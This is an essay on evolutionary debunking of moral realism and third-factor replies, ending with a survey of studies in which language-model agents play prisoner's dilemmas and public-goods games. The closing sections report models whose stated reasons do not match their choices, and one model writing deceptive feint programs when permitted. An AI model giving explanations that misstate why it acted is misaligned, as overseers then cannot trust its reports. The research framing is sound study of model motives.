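Koon tries to make the argument with a weaker assumption, which is that selection disposed us to accept that other people's lives have value and that we sometimes ought to act against our own wishes and interests. Almost every moral theory depends on these two ideas, so if we have no good reason to believe them, the rest of our moral beliefs are in doubt too. But simple models of reciprocity don't produce even these ideas. Tit for tat doesn't take the other player's payoff into account, and using it in a long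 match serves the player's own interests. Frank's theory of commitment comes closer, because guilt makes Ben share money he could safely keep.

The models are more useful for a different debunking argument, which Mogensen prefers. If our moral outlook depends on accidents of ancestry, we could easily have had a different one. Whales, for example, have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals whose spines flexed up and down, not because horizontal tails are better for swimming than the vertical tails of fish. Koon cites Richard Wrangham's theory that bonobos became more peaceful than chimpanzees because they had no gorillas competing with them for food. Models of reputation show how moral rules could also depend on such accidents. Stern judging condemns Dan for helping a cheat and simple standing doesn't, yet both can sustain cooperation under some conditions.

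If chance decided which of these rules our ancestors adopted, someone who condemns Dan would have approved of him had her ancestors been slightly different. Mogensen thinks this should trouble her in the same way as meeting people who disagree with her, because she has no special reason to trust her own intuitions over theirs. The argument gives her less reason to doubt that Ben was wrong to refuse Ann, since all of the leading eight condemn his refusal.

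## Whether selection for cooperation could track real moral reasons

Moral realists can deny that it would be a coincidence if selection for cooperation had given us true moral beliefs. Since about 2010, several philosophers have developed third-factor replies, in which one fact explains both why we hold the beliefs and why they are true. By analogy, a low barometer reading is a good sign of a storm, even though neither causes the other, because low air pressure leads to both.

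### Four versions of the reply

Klenk (2018) explains in *Third factor explanations and disagreement in metaethics* that a third-factor reply has two parts. The first is an evolutionary explanation of why we came to value acts with some natural feature, such as helping people survive. The second is a bridge principle, the claim that acts with this feature are good. If the bridge principle is true, selection has led us to value something that really is good, even though its goodness played no part in the process.

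In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), David Enoch thinks that realists have to explain why our beliefs about what is good or right match truths that don't depend on us. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) points out, a realist like Enoch can't say that these truths influence our beliefs, because he thinks moral truths cause nothing. He connects the two by assuming that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Creatures that valued what helped them survive left more descendants, so their descendants tend to value something good. This reduces many coincidences to one, that selection favours survival and survival happens to be good.

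Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, starts from pleasure and pain, while Erik Wielenberg starts from evolved mental abilities, such as reason. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Wielenberg claims that if rights exist at all, any creature with certain mental abilities has them. A creature also needs such abilities to believe it has rights, so if rights exist, people who believe they have them are correct.

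Kevin Brosnan's version, in *Do the evolutionary origins of our moral beliefs undermine moral knowledge?* (2011), is the closest to the models of cooperation. He suggests that helping one another increased our ancestors' fitness and promoted their well-being, and that promoting well-being may be part of what makes cooperation good.

| | What selection produced | Bridge principle |
|---|---|---|
| Enoch | A tendency to value what helps us survive | Survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good |
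| Skarsaune | Pleasure in things that helped our ancestors reproduce | Pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it |
| Wielenberg | Abilities that let us reason and think about rights | If there are rights, creatures with these abilities have them |
| Brosnan | The belief that cooperation is good | Behaviour that promotes well-being tends to be good |

Skarsaune argues that if his bridge principle is true, selection led our ancestors to value food and company and also made these things good for them by making them pleasant. He sees no objection in this match between what they valued and what was good for them. If the principle is false, he argues, we are wrong about a great deal, including our belief that a root canal is better with an anaesthetic, and realists would have to accept this whatever our evolutionary history.

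Sharon Street objected that a sensation is painful only if we are averse to it, so the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. Skarsaune replies that realists deny only that this badness depends on our beliefs. A cat with a broken leg, for example, dislikes what it feels without having any beliefs about value.

This defence leaves out much of what selection for cooperation produced. Skarsaune treats our tendency to return favours and injuries as a separate influence, and allows that some influences of this kind may have led us away from the truth. He thinks they are weaker than pleasure and pain, because people can reject the beliefs they encourage. Christian ethics, for example, tells people to do good to their enemies. But preachers have had to repeat this for two thousand years, which suggests that the urge to repay an injury is not weak. The fact that we enjoy returning favours doesn't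 help the defence either, because many people also enjoy revenge, and at most their pleasure is good for them, which doesn't make the revenge right.

### The argument from well-being

For beliefs about cooperation, realists therefore need something like Brosnan's version. We can set it out in four steps:

1. Selection favoured the belief that cooperation is good, because people who held it helped one another more and left more descendants.
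2. Cooperation promotes well-being.
3. Behaviour that promotes well-being tends to be good.
4. So cooperation tends to be good, and people who believe this tend to be right.

Debunkers such as Joyce and Street argue that selection would have given us the same moral beliefs whether or not they were true. Brosnan replies that these beliefs could still be a sign of the truth, as a barometer is a sign of a storm. Selection can also produce traits it didn't favour for their own sake, such as the whiteness of bones, which was no help to our ancestors. Similarly, selection could have favoured a moral sense only because it made people cooperate, and that sense could also be accurate.

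Some made-up numbers show how the connection would work. Suppose people have opinions about 200 kinds of behaviour, half of which promote well-being. They approve of 80 percent of those and 30 percent of the others. Suppose also that 90 percent of the kinds that promote well-being are good, compared with 20 percent of the others, and that within each half people approve of good and bad kinds at the same rate.

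| | Kinds of behaviour | Good | Approved of | Approved of and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes well-being | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| Does not | 100 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 110 | 110 | 78 |

People approve of 110 of the 200 kinds, and 78 of those 110, or 71 percent, are good. Of all 200 kinds, 55 percent are good, so approval is some evidence of goodness, even though goodness never influenced what people approved of.

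The strength of the connection depends on two differences. If p is the share of behaviour that promotes well-being, the share that is both approved of and good exceeds what we would expect by chance by

p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.0875.

The first difference, 0.8 − 0.3, measures how closely people's approval follows well-being, and psychologists could try to estimate it. The second, 0.9 − 0.2, measures how closely goodness follows well-being. If the second difference were zero, approval would be no guide to goodness. No experiment can measure it, because it comes from the moral premise in step 3.

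### Whether the reply is circular

A debunker will object that step 3 is a product of the moral sense that her argument calls into question. Koon first considers a cruder reply, from a realist who says that her moral beliefs must be reliable because her moral intuitions confirm them. This realist reasons like an astrologer who, told that the planets have no way of influencing our lives, answers that her horoscopes must be reliable because she has seen it written in the stars. Koon regards third-factor replies as more sophisticated versions of this one. He worries that we accept even the seeming platitude that well-being has something to do with goodness only because well-being seems good to us.

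Realists answer that we have to rely on a faculty to show that it is reliable. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, gives the example of someone who wonders whether she is good at mathematics. She might work out the 42nd decimal of pi and compare her result with the right answer, but she, or whoever told her the answer, had to use mathematics to find it. Similarly, we may say that selection gave our ancestors good eyes because those who couldn't see cliffs fell off them, but we know about cliffs because we have seen them. Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, asks whether there is any good reason to think that evolution can explain why perception is reliable but not why moral judgment is.

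This comparison works against a debunker who demands that realists prove their moral sense reliable from scratch, but it is weaker against Koon, who claims to have evidence that our moral sense is unreliable. We may trust our eyes without proof, but Alex should stop trusting his once he learns that his coffee may have contained a drug that makes people see geese.

Perception also has an advantage that the comparison leaves out. We can check sight by touch, and the check can fail, as when someone reaches for a step that isn't there. Assuming that well-being is good gives us no such check on whether selection led us to the truth about it, because the assumption guarantees that the answer is yes.

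### Klenk on the immunity pill

Andrew Moon tried to show how a belief can protect the faculty that produced it from doubt. Suppose a pill ruins the judgment of 95 percent of the people who take it. Before you take it, a scientist you know to be trustworthy tells you that you are one of the 5 percent who are immune. It seems reasonable to go on trusting your judgment after taking the pill, although you need that judgment to remember what the scientist said and draw the right conclusion. Moon thinks that what you already know prevents you from ever getting a reason to doubt yourself. If the bridge principle could do the same for realists, they would not be arguing in a circle.

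Klenk objects that the pill could also have affected your memory. Suppose that Anton is immune and Bert isn't. Both remember a scientist telling them that they were immune, but Bert's memory is false. Everything seems the same to both of them, so neither can tell whether he is Anton or Bert, and Klenk concludes that neither should rely on what he remembers. Anton is better off than Bert only if what he may reasonably believe can depend on facts that he can't check from his own point of view. Philosophers called externalists think that it can, and Klenk argues that Moon's defence works only if they are right.

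Even then, Klenk thinks that moral realists can't use it. The pill case depends on timing, and the timing looks worse in the moral case. You heard that you were immune before you took the pill, but none of us believed that well-being is good before selection had shaped our moral sense. A realist may have believed it before she read about evolution, but that is like learning after dinner that someone had put the pill in your soup. Beliefs you formed after eating the soup don't protect you, even if you formed them before you learned about the pill.

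Klenk's argument assumes that our evolutionary history gives us a reason to doubt our moral beliefs. He acknowledges that this assumption is controversial, and that realists who can show it is false don't need Moon's defence. A realist who shares Thomas Kelly's view of evidence may say it is false, since on that view she never had to set aside her belief that suffering is bad.

### What explains the bridge principle

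Critics have more recently raised a problem that would remain even if the reply were not circular. A third factor can explain both why we believe "it was good of Ann to share her food" and why that belief is true. Sharing promotes well-being, which explains why selection disposed us to approve of it and, given the bridge principle that well-being is good, why it was good. But no third factor seems to explain both why we believe the bridge principle itself and why it is true. Realists usually think that such basic principles are true without anything further making them true. In answering the debunker, they have also conceded that the truth of the principle didn't cause us to believe it.

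The critics' conclusion follows if we should give up every belief that we can't connect to its truth in one of these two ways. In that case, realists would have to give up their basic moral principles and everything they had used those principles to support.

The requirement is plausible for beliefs about storms or paint, but less so for mathematics. If numbers have no effect on us and nothing further makes basic arithmetic true, the belief that two and two make four may also fail the requirement, and most of us are more confident of that belief than of the requirement. But a realist who argues this way is no longer relying on a third factor. She is arguing that we may believe her basic principles without explaining how we came to get them right, and if that argument works, she hardly needs the rest of her reply.

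Cuneo (2018), in *The Evolutionary Challenge to Knowing Moral Reasons*, also thinks that third-factor views face several objections. He argues that the challenge itself depends on an ambitious claim about how far evolution has shaped our moral judgment, and that realists can plausibly reject this claim. They would still need to explain how our judgments are linked to moral truths, so he looks to constitutive explanations, which appeal to what something is rather than to what caused it.

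### Creatures that evolved to harm outsiders

Suppose that creatures called Raiders live in small bands and compete for a few fertile valleys. Bands that attack their neighbours gain land, and Raiders who think it good to harm outsiders fight harder. The belief therefore spreads. When a Raider philosopher discovers this history, she defends the belief as follows:

1. Selection favoured the belief that harming outsiders is good, because bands that held it won more land and left more descendants.
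2. Harming outsiders strengthens our band.
3. Whatever strengthens our band tends to be good.
4. So harming outsiders tends to be good, and Raiders who believe this tend to be right.

Her argument has the same form as the argument from well-being. We think its third step is false, but she is just as confident that our third step is false when we apply it to outsiders.

Klenk reports that Folke Tersman proposed restricting the bridge principles people may use. On this proposal, the beliefs someone wants to defend must support the bridge principle and be varied enough to amount to more than platitudes. The principle must also allow an explanation of where dissenters have gone wrong. The Raiders could meet both conditions. They may have hundreds of beliefs about courage, captives and tribute that fit their principle, and they may attribute a dissenter's views to a lack of imagination. Klenk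 denies that disagreement restricts third-factor replies, partly because anthropological research suggests that people agree about a varied set of moral beliefs. Even if people do agree about these beliefs, the Raiders also agree with one another.

The Raiders couldn't use all four versions of the reply unchanged. Wielenberg's principle implies that outsiders who can reason have rights, and Enoch's implies that the outsiders' survival is at least somewhat good. So a third-factor reply can imply that some evolved codes are wrong, depending on its bridge principle.

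A realist can also say that a bad argument doesn't discredit a good one of the same form. If well-being really is good and raiding isn't, her argument has true premises and the Raider's doesn't. This is correct, so the Raiders don't refute her. But she can't use the third-factor reply to find out which of them is right, because it assumes that well-being is good. It can show someone who already accepts this how our moral beliefs could be true, but it offers nothing new to anyone who wonders whether we are more like the Raiders than we think.

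### Loyalty to one's own group

Selection can favor cooperation even when there are plausible moral reasons against it, and this can happen in more ordinary cases than Raiders. Suppose the only two bakers in a town agree to double their prices. Each could win customers by charging less, so keeping the agreement is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and tit for tat could help them keep it. Both bakers do better, but everyone else pays twice as much for bread. Step 2 of the argument from well-being is true only if we count just the well-being of the people who cooperate, or if their cooperation doesn't harm others more than it benefits the cooperators.

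Selection for loyalty to one's group can have similar results on a larger scale. Suppose a village of 10 families diverts a stream. Each family gains 2 sacks of grain, while each of 20 families downstream loses 3. The village gains 20 sacks in total and the downstream families lose 60. If selection favoured people who approved of whatever helped their own group, the villagers will tend to approve of the diversion. Anyone who thinks well-being matters equally wherever it occurs will say they are wrong.

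In the example with 200 kinds of behaviour, suppose people's approval is reversed whenever their group's interests conflict with those of outsiders. They then approve of only 30 percent of the behaviour that promotes everyone's well-being and 80 percent of the rest. Of the 110 kinds they approve of, 27 + 16 = 43 are good, or 39 percent, which is less than the 55 percent expected from choosing at random. If a fifth of all cases are conflicts like this, approval is right about 65 percent of the time overall. If half are, it is right 55 percent of the time, which is no better than choosing at random.

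A realist who accepts the argument from well-being should therefore trust her moral sense less when judging outsiders. Loyalty is suspect when people take it as a reason to ignore the harm they do to others. But a father who feeds his own children first may have a good moral reason, and all children might be better off if parents did this.

Brosnan thinks that reflection can correct such mistakes. People who believe we should help only our relatives, or only members of our community, can ask why we should help anyone. If they answer that help relieves suffering, they may come to see that a stranger's suffering counts too. McKay's objection to FitzPatrick applies here, since selection has also shaped the idea that suffering matters. This matters less if we may assume that well-being is good, but a third-factor reply gives us no reason to choose everyone's well-being over our own group's.

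Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* raises this difficulty for Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's evolutionary argument against partial concern. If their argument succeeds, Kahane says, they must also give up the belief that suffering is bad, because selection can explain that too. If they find a way to defend that belief, their argument no longer rules out partial concern either. A realist who wants to keep compassion and drop hostility to outsiders needs a moral argument for doing so.

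### What a successful reply would defend

Brosnan claims only that selection could have tracked moral truths imperfectly, and says he is not arguing that we have moral knowledge. His argument would support the belief that it is usually good to cooperate with people when this harms nobody else. It would give less support to detailed beliefs about whom to punish or how much to forgive, since different rules may sustain cooperation equally well.

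The reply also would not show that tit for tat is moral, because it defends beliefs, and a program that plays tit for tat has none. We could say that the program has good effects when it helps two players get 3 points each instead of 1, if points represent well-being, but vaccines also have good effects, and that doesn't make them moral. The program also has bad effects when the two bakers use it to keep the price of bread high.

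Timothy Williamson argues in *Good as Usual* (2025) that we know many moral truths that don't depend on our minds. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, replies that knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do, and presents this as a new version of the open question. One of the bakers may know that he ought to lower his prices and still be deciding whether to lower them. Williamson could answer that the baker's question is already settled and that the baker is only reluctant to act on the answer. But if Clarke-Doane is right, we would still have to decide whether to cooperate even after showing that selection led us to true beliefs about cooperation.

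## What language-model agents' cooperation shows about their motives

A program that plays tit for tat has no hidden motive, because five numbers determine all its moves. Large language models are harder to understand. They learn to continue text by training on vast amounts of human writing, and companies then train them to follow instructions and give answers that people like. To make one play a repeated game, researchers describe the rules in a prompt, ask for a move, and add the result to the next prompt. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that two early models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than people usually do, and described this as a sign of "favorable alignment with positive values". But a model could also cooperate for reasons that have little to do with values.

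### Four explanations of a cooperative move

A model may cooperate because it is imitating people. Its training text includes stories about loyal friends, as well as textbooks that explain the prisoner's dilemma and praise tit for tat. It may be following an explicit or implied instruction in the prompt. It may be calculating that cooperation will earn it more points later, which would be a prudential motive. Or it may have a stable preference for other people's good, which would be a moral motive.

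The four explanations predict different things when the game changes:

| Cooperation comes from | The last round is known | All payoffs are ten times larger | The same game has a new story | Nobody can see the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Does what people do in similar texts | Changes if people write differently about large sums | Changes if the story resembles different texts | Does what people do in similar texts |
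| Obedience | No change unless the prompt asks for one | No change | Changes if the new words suggest a different task | No change |
| Calculation | Defects at the end, and perhaps earlier | No change | No change | Defects if it was protecting a reputation |
| Concern for others | Keeps cooperating | No change | No change if the effects on others are clear | Keeps cooperating |

Scaling up all the payoffs makes no difference to an agent that simply picks the larger one, because 50 is more than 30 just as 5 is more than 3. The last column is the hardest to test because researchers can tell a model that nobody is watching only by writing it in a prompt, and the model may have learned from stories what people do when they read such a message. A single round against an unknown player comes fairly close to being unobserved, since the move can't affect how anyone treats the model later.

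Imitation is also hard to rule out, because people write about calculating and caring characters as well as cooperative ones. But researchers can rule out the simplest form, in which a model only recognises famous strategies by name. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. o4-mini was right about 88 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84 percent of the time. Models can therefore often work out what a strategy does, though this doesn't show why they would choose it.

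### Models that stop cooperating when it doesn't pay

A model that cares about the other player should sometimes cooperate at its own expense. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, using ten-round games whose length the models knew. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. One of GPT-4's opponents defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, which earned it 90 points over those nine rounds instead of the 72 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

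Akata and colleagues then relabelled the moves, changed their order and paid in points, dollars or coins. Joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 percent in all but two versions, both of which used coins. New cover stories didn't make GPT-4 forgiving either. When the prompt revealed that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. These results fit a calculating player much better than one that cares about its opponent. But GPT-4 began cooperating again when the prompt said that other players sometimes make mistakes. People respond to this information in the same way, so GPT-4 could have been imitating them. A calculating player might also have cooperated for a while to avoid retaliation, though not in the last round.

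More recent models seem to follow incentives closely. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When there was only one round, all the modern models defected every time. The study then added ways to make cooperation profitable: repeating the game, showing players one another's past behaviour, letting players sign contracts, and letting them hand their decision to a mediator.

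Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1. A selfish player should therefore cooperate whatever the other does. A mediator that players can delegate to can achieve something similar. It cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too, and at most 1 otherwise.

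Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation between capable models. Repetition was much less effective when the models' co-players varied. Cooperation under these arrangements increased when the researchers applied replicator dynamics to the models. Most of the models' justifications included maximising their own payoff.

However, the models were instructed to pursue selfish goals, so a model that defected may only have been following those instructions. A woman who loves her brother will still try to take his queen if they agree to play chess. The experiment is evidence against an unconditional tendency to cooperate, but not against a concern for others that is set aside when the rules of a game require it.

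*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by leaving the goal out of the prompt. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put in a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven were in the same group, each token in the pool returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who contributed it. Players could also choose to join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. All players' labels changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

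Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. O1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed only 5.4, and 69 percent of its contributions were 5 tokens or less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models cooperate. But it doesn't always make them free-ride, since another reasoning model, o3-mini at its medium setting, contributed about 11 tokens a round and never 5 or less. The models also differed in their training, and in *CoopEval* recent models defected in single rounds with or without extended reasoning.

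A player can also cooperate out of calculation, if it thinks the other player will make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent, and then had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but never at higher levels.

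Many of the models treated the score as the probability s that the other player would make the same move. With the standard payoffs, cooperating then earns 3s on average. If the other player would always defect against a defector, defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/3. If the other player would match a defector with probability s and otherwise cooperate, defecting earns s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s on average, so cooperating is better when s is above 5/7. Neither calculation includes the other player's payoff. Kundu and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning often referred to the model's own payoff and almost never to the total for both players.

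Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. Under evidential decision theory, you should treat your own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do, while under causal decision theory, you should ignore this evidence unless your choice affects theirs. People who share a cake equally because they expect a stranger to copy them are probably confused, but two copies of one model may well make the same choice. Calculation doesn't explain all the results, though, because Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable, so they had nothing to calculate with.

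### Cooperation that helps nobody

Neither calculation nor concern explains cooperation that helps no one. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for such cooperation in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If all six contribute their fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group when p is above 1/2, and at p = 0 every unit in the pool is wasted.

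Huynh and colleagues filled all six places with copies of one model and tried five models. In one version of the prompt, they added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The average player contributed as follows:

| Model | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10 percent risk, goal stated | 90 percent risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
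| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models paid to prevent a disaster that couldn't happen. They might have cared about the group and not realized that their payments were useless. But Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying once the prompt stated a selfish goal, so they could apparently tell that there was no disaster to prevent.

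The ordinary prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, which suggests that the models paid out of obedience. But removing such language made little difference, and most models still paid when there was no risk. Contributions also didn't fall when Huynh and colleagues deleted two hints about dividing the cost equally. The models may have learned from human text that people in a group should each pay their share, and worked out the share from the target. If so, their fairness would be a habit that doesn't depend on whether it does any good.

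Strong aversion to risk could explain why Claude and Gemini paid as much at a 10 percent risk as at 90 percent, but it can't explain why they paid at zero risk. It also can't explain why Qwen's players, given the ordinary prompt, usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. That put 18 × 6 = 108 units in the pool, which was short of the target. At a 90 percent risk, each player could then expect to keep only 2.2 units instead of 20. Qwen skipped the last payment just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't. This looks like the decline in people's contributions towards the end of similar games, but it doesn't seem to have the same selfish motive.

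Some models kept contributing after the group had reached its target. Playing alongside five programs that always contributed 4 units, Grok put another 16.2 units into the pool after that point, and Qwen put in 8.1. The prompt didn't show the running total, so the two models may have added it up wrongly. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little or nothing once the target was met.

An older model, GPT-4o, also cooperated with little regard for results. Lu and colleagues had it play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. In one version, both players got 45 points if they cooperated, while someone who defected against a cooperator got 90 and left the other with 10. After the first player cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 90 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for people. Cooperating gave the two players 90 points in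 total, but defecting would have given them 100, so someone who cared equally about both would have defected. GPT-4o's behaviour fits either a dislike of unequal outcomes or a rule of returning cooperation. It returned cooperation at least 90 percent of the time in all six versions of the payoffs, while people did so 15 to 50 percent of the time, which makes a fixed rule more likely.

Merely changing the size of the payoffs can affect how models play too. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more when the numbers were small, and Mistral Large defected more when they were large. A player that simply adds up payoffs, whether its own or everyone's, would have no reason to do either. The numbers are called payoffs in the study but seem to have been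 penalties, since two defectors got 6 each and two cooperators got 2 each. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have misunderstood them in one condition. Presenting the same game in Vietnamese instead of English often changed the results as well.

To infer the models' "behavioural intentions" from their moves, the same study used a classifier trained on simulated games to recognise four strategies. Of its confident labels for GPT-4o's play, 34 percent were win-stay lose-shift, 26 percent were unconditional cooperation and 10 percent were unconditional defection. An intention here is just a strategy. If two players cooperate throughout a match, tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves, so the record can't show which strategy a player followed or why.

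### Building a motive in

Some researchers have tried to give agents a moral motive instead of looking for one. In 2023, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi did this with simple reinforcement-learning agents, which try different moves and come to favour those that earn more reward. They rewarded some agents for the total payoff of both players and penalised others for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

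With the standard payoffs, an agent rewarded for the two players' combined payoff gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. It should therefore learn to cooperate even with a partner that exploits it every time. An agent that loses reward only for betraying a cooperator has no reason to prefer either move against a defector. Both rewards express recognisable moral ideas, but only the second protects the agent from exploitation. The same researchers later used rewards of this kind to train a small language model. They reported that the model could unlearn a selfish strategy and that some of what it learned carried over to other games.

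Lu and colleagues used worked examples instead of rewards. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with the choices and calculations of a selfish player, and another on 400 with those of *homo moralis*, who gives some weight to what would happen if the other player did the same as her. Without this training, GPT-4o cooperated a lot whether the prompt told it to be selfish or Kantian, and it didn't adjust properly to the payoffs.

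After training, the selfish copy never cooperated as second mover, while the Kantian copy returned cooperation 89 percent of the time. But the selfish copy always cooperated when it moved first, even when its own stated expectations implied that defecting would earn it more. In one game, with payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10, it expected the other player to cooperate 48 percent of the time if it cooperated and 47 percent if it defected. Cooperating first would then earn 0.48 × 65 + 0.52 × 10 = 36.4 on average, and defecting first would earn 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 25 = 55.6. The training had changed the model's choices but had not made it consistently maximise its own payoff.

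Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices as two competing sellers. When the prompts encouraged high prices, the original GPT-4o charged almost as much as a monopolist, and the Kantian copy charged the least. If the formula counts only the sellers' profits, it favors high prices, because a seller who imagines her rival charging the same price should see that both would profit from a high one. The Kantian copy's low prices may seem to show concern for customers. Perhaps the examples brought out a broader idea of fair dealing that the model had already learned from human text. If so, the researchers built in something other than the motive they had written down.

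### Whether a reward or a persona is a motive

A reward is a number that a training program uses to decide how to change an agent. The reward can stop when training stops, and the agent will still behave as it learned to. Like natural selection, a reward can help explain a motive but isn't one. An agent rewarded for both players' points might come to care about the other player, or it might only learn to pick a particular move in one kind of game. The simple agents of 2023 could learn little more than that. The question is open for language models, and we have to see what they do when cooperating would hurt someone outside the game, as it does when two bakers agree to double their prices.

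A persona is even easier to add and remove. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers using language-model agents, each assigned a moral type. Some cared only about themselves, some about relatives, some about anyone who shared their moral concern, and some about everyone. They could hunt together, share food, talk, rob and fight, and their children inherited their type. In 20 runs under four sets of conditions, selfish agents did badly, while those who cared about everyone or about anyone who shared their moral concern survived most reliably.

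Unlike simpler models, the simulation includes the time and effort it takes to judge other people's characters, so it can help us see which dispositions might spread under those conditions. It can't show that the agents had moral motives, because part of the program checked before each action that the agent's plan fitted its assigned type. Zhou and colleagues describe individual agents' behaviour as instruction-following, and claim to have discovered only what happened to the population.

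Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that instructions also affect play in a less familiar game. They told the model Kimi K2 to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception, or to deceive when this was useful, and then had it write programs that competed for coins on a grid. Only the programs written with permission to deceive used feints. The coin game has no well-known equivalent of tit for tat, so the model couldn't simply have copied a famous strategy, but the different goals came from the prompt.

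A model with a generous persona may resemble an actor who plays a generous character but is mean at home. It may stop cooperating when the next prompt describes a selfish character, in which case its only stable disposition may be obedience to the prompt. In the 2025 study by Huynh and colleagues, models with selfish personas contributed to a public good at most about 2 percent of the time.

Comparing a model to an actor is not quite fair, because a model may have no character apart from the ones that training and prompts produce. On Dennett's view, we could say that a model wants to help if assuming so reliably predicted what it did, including in situations nobody had described to it. A persona could pass that test for as long as it lasted, but its motive would be temporary rather than a stable preference for other people's good. GPT-4o's prompted personas don't seem to have passed even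 this test, since their choices didn't follow the payoffs as their descriptions implied.

These games are a questionable test of concern for others. Someone keeps the money when people play for it, but nobody ends up better off when seven copies of a model play for tokens. A model that cared about people would have no reason to give up points for another copy unless it treated the points as representing someone's welfare. A model may therefore defect even though it cares about people, or cooperate only because it knows how such games usually go.

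### What stated reasons are worth

A model's explanation of its choice may not reveal its motive. In a single prisoner's dilemma that the prompt presented as a matter between friends, GPT-4 explained that a one-time choice reveals how much friends trust each other and leaves no later chance to put things right. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* reports this as a surprising reason to cooperate. A loyal friend might give the same reason, but so might a model that had read about many loyal friends and had no concern for the other player.

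Reasons can also be less moral than the behaviour they accompany. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the models' explanations. Models that grew more cooperative gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than models that increasingly defected. Yet in one published example, Llama 3.3 explains that contributing all its tokens will increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Llama got back less than it contributed for each token, so this was a mistake unless rewards from other players made up the difference. If the explanation is accurate, Llama cooperated because it was trying to benefit itself.

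A model's answers about a game may have little influence on how it plays. In separate conversations, Huynh and colleagues asked which course of action had the higher average payoff in the disaster game. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Similarly, in Lu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time when it moved first, but expected other players to do so only 53 percent of the time. People's expectations were much closer to their own behaviour.

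Stated reasoning is better evidence when it comes before the choice and leads to correct predictions. Kundu and colleagues found that models' responses to similarity scores changed with the payoffs roughly as the calculations in their reasoning implied, and that the match improved when the models reasoned longer. This suggests that the calculations helped produce the choices. A statement such as "I want us both to do well" is harder to test because it fits almost any cooperative move. Researchers could replace it with "I want to do well" and let the model continue. If the model still made the same move, the original statement probably wasn't the reason for it.

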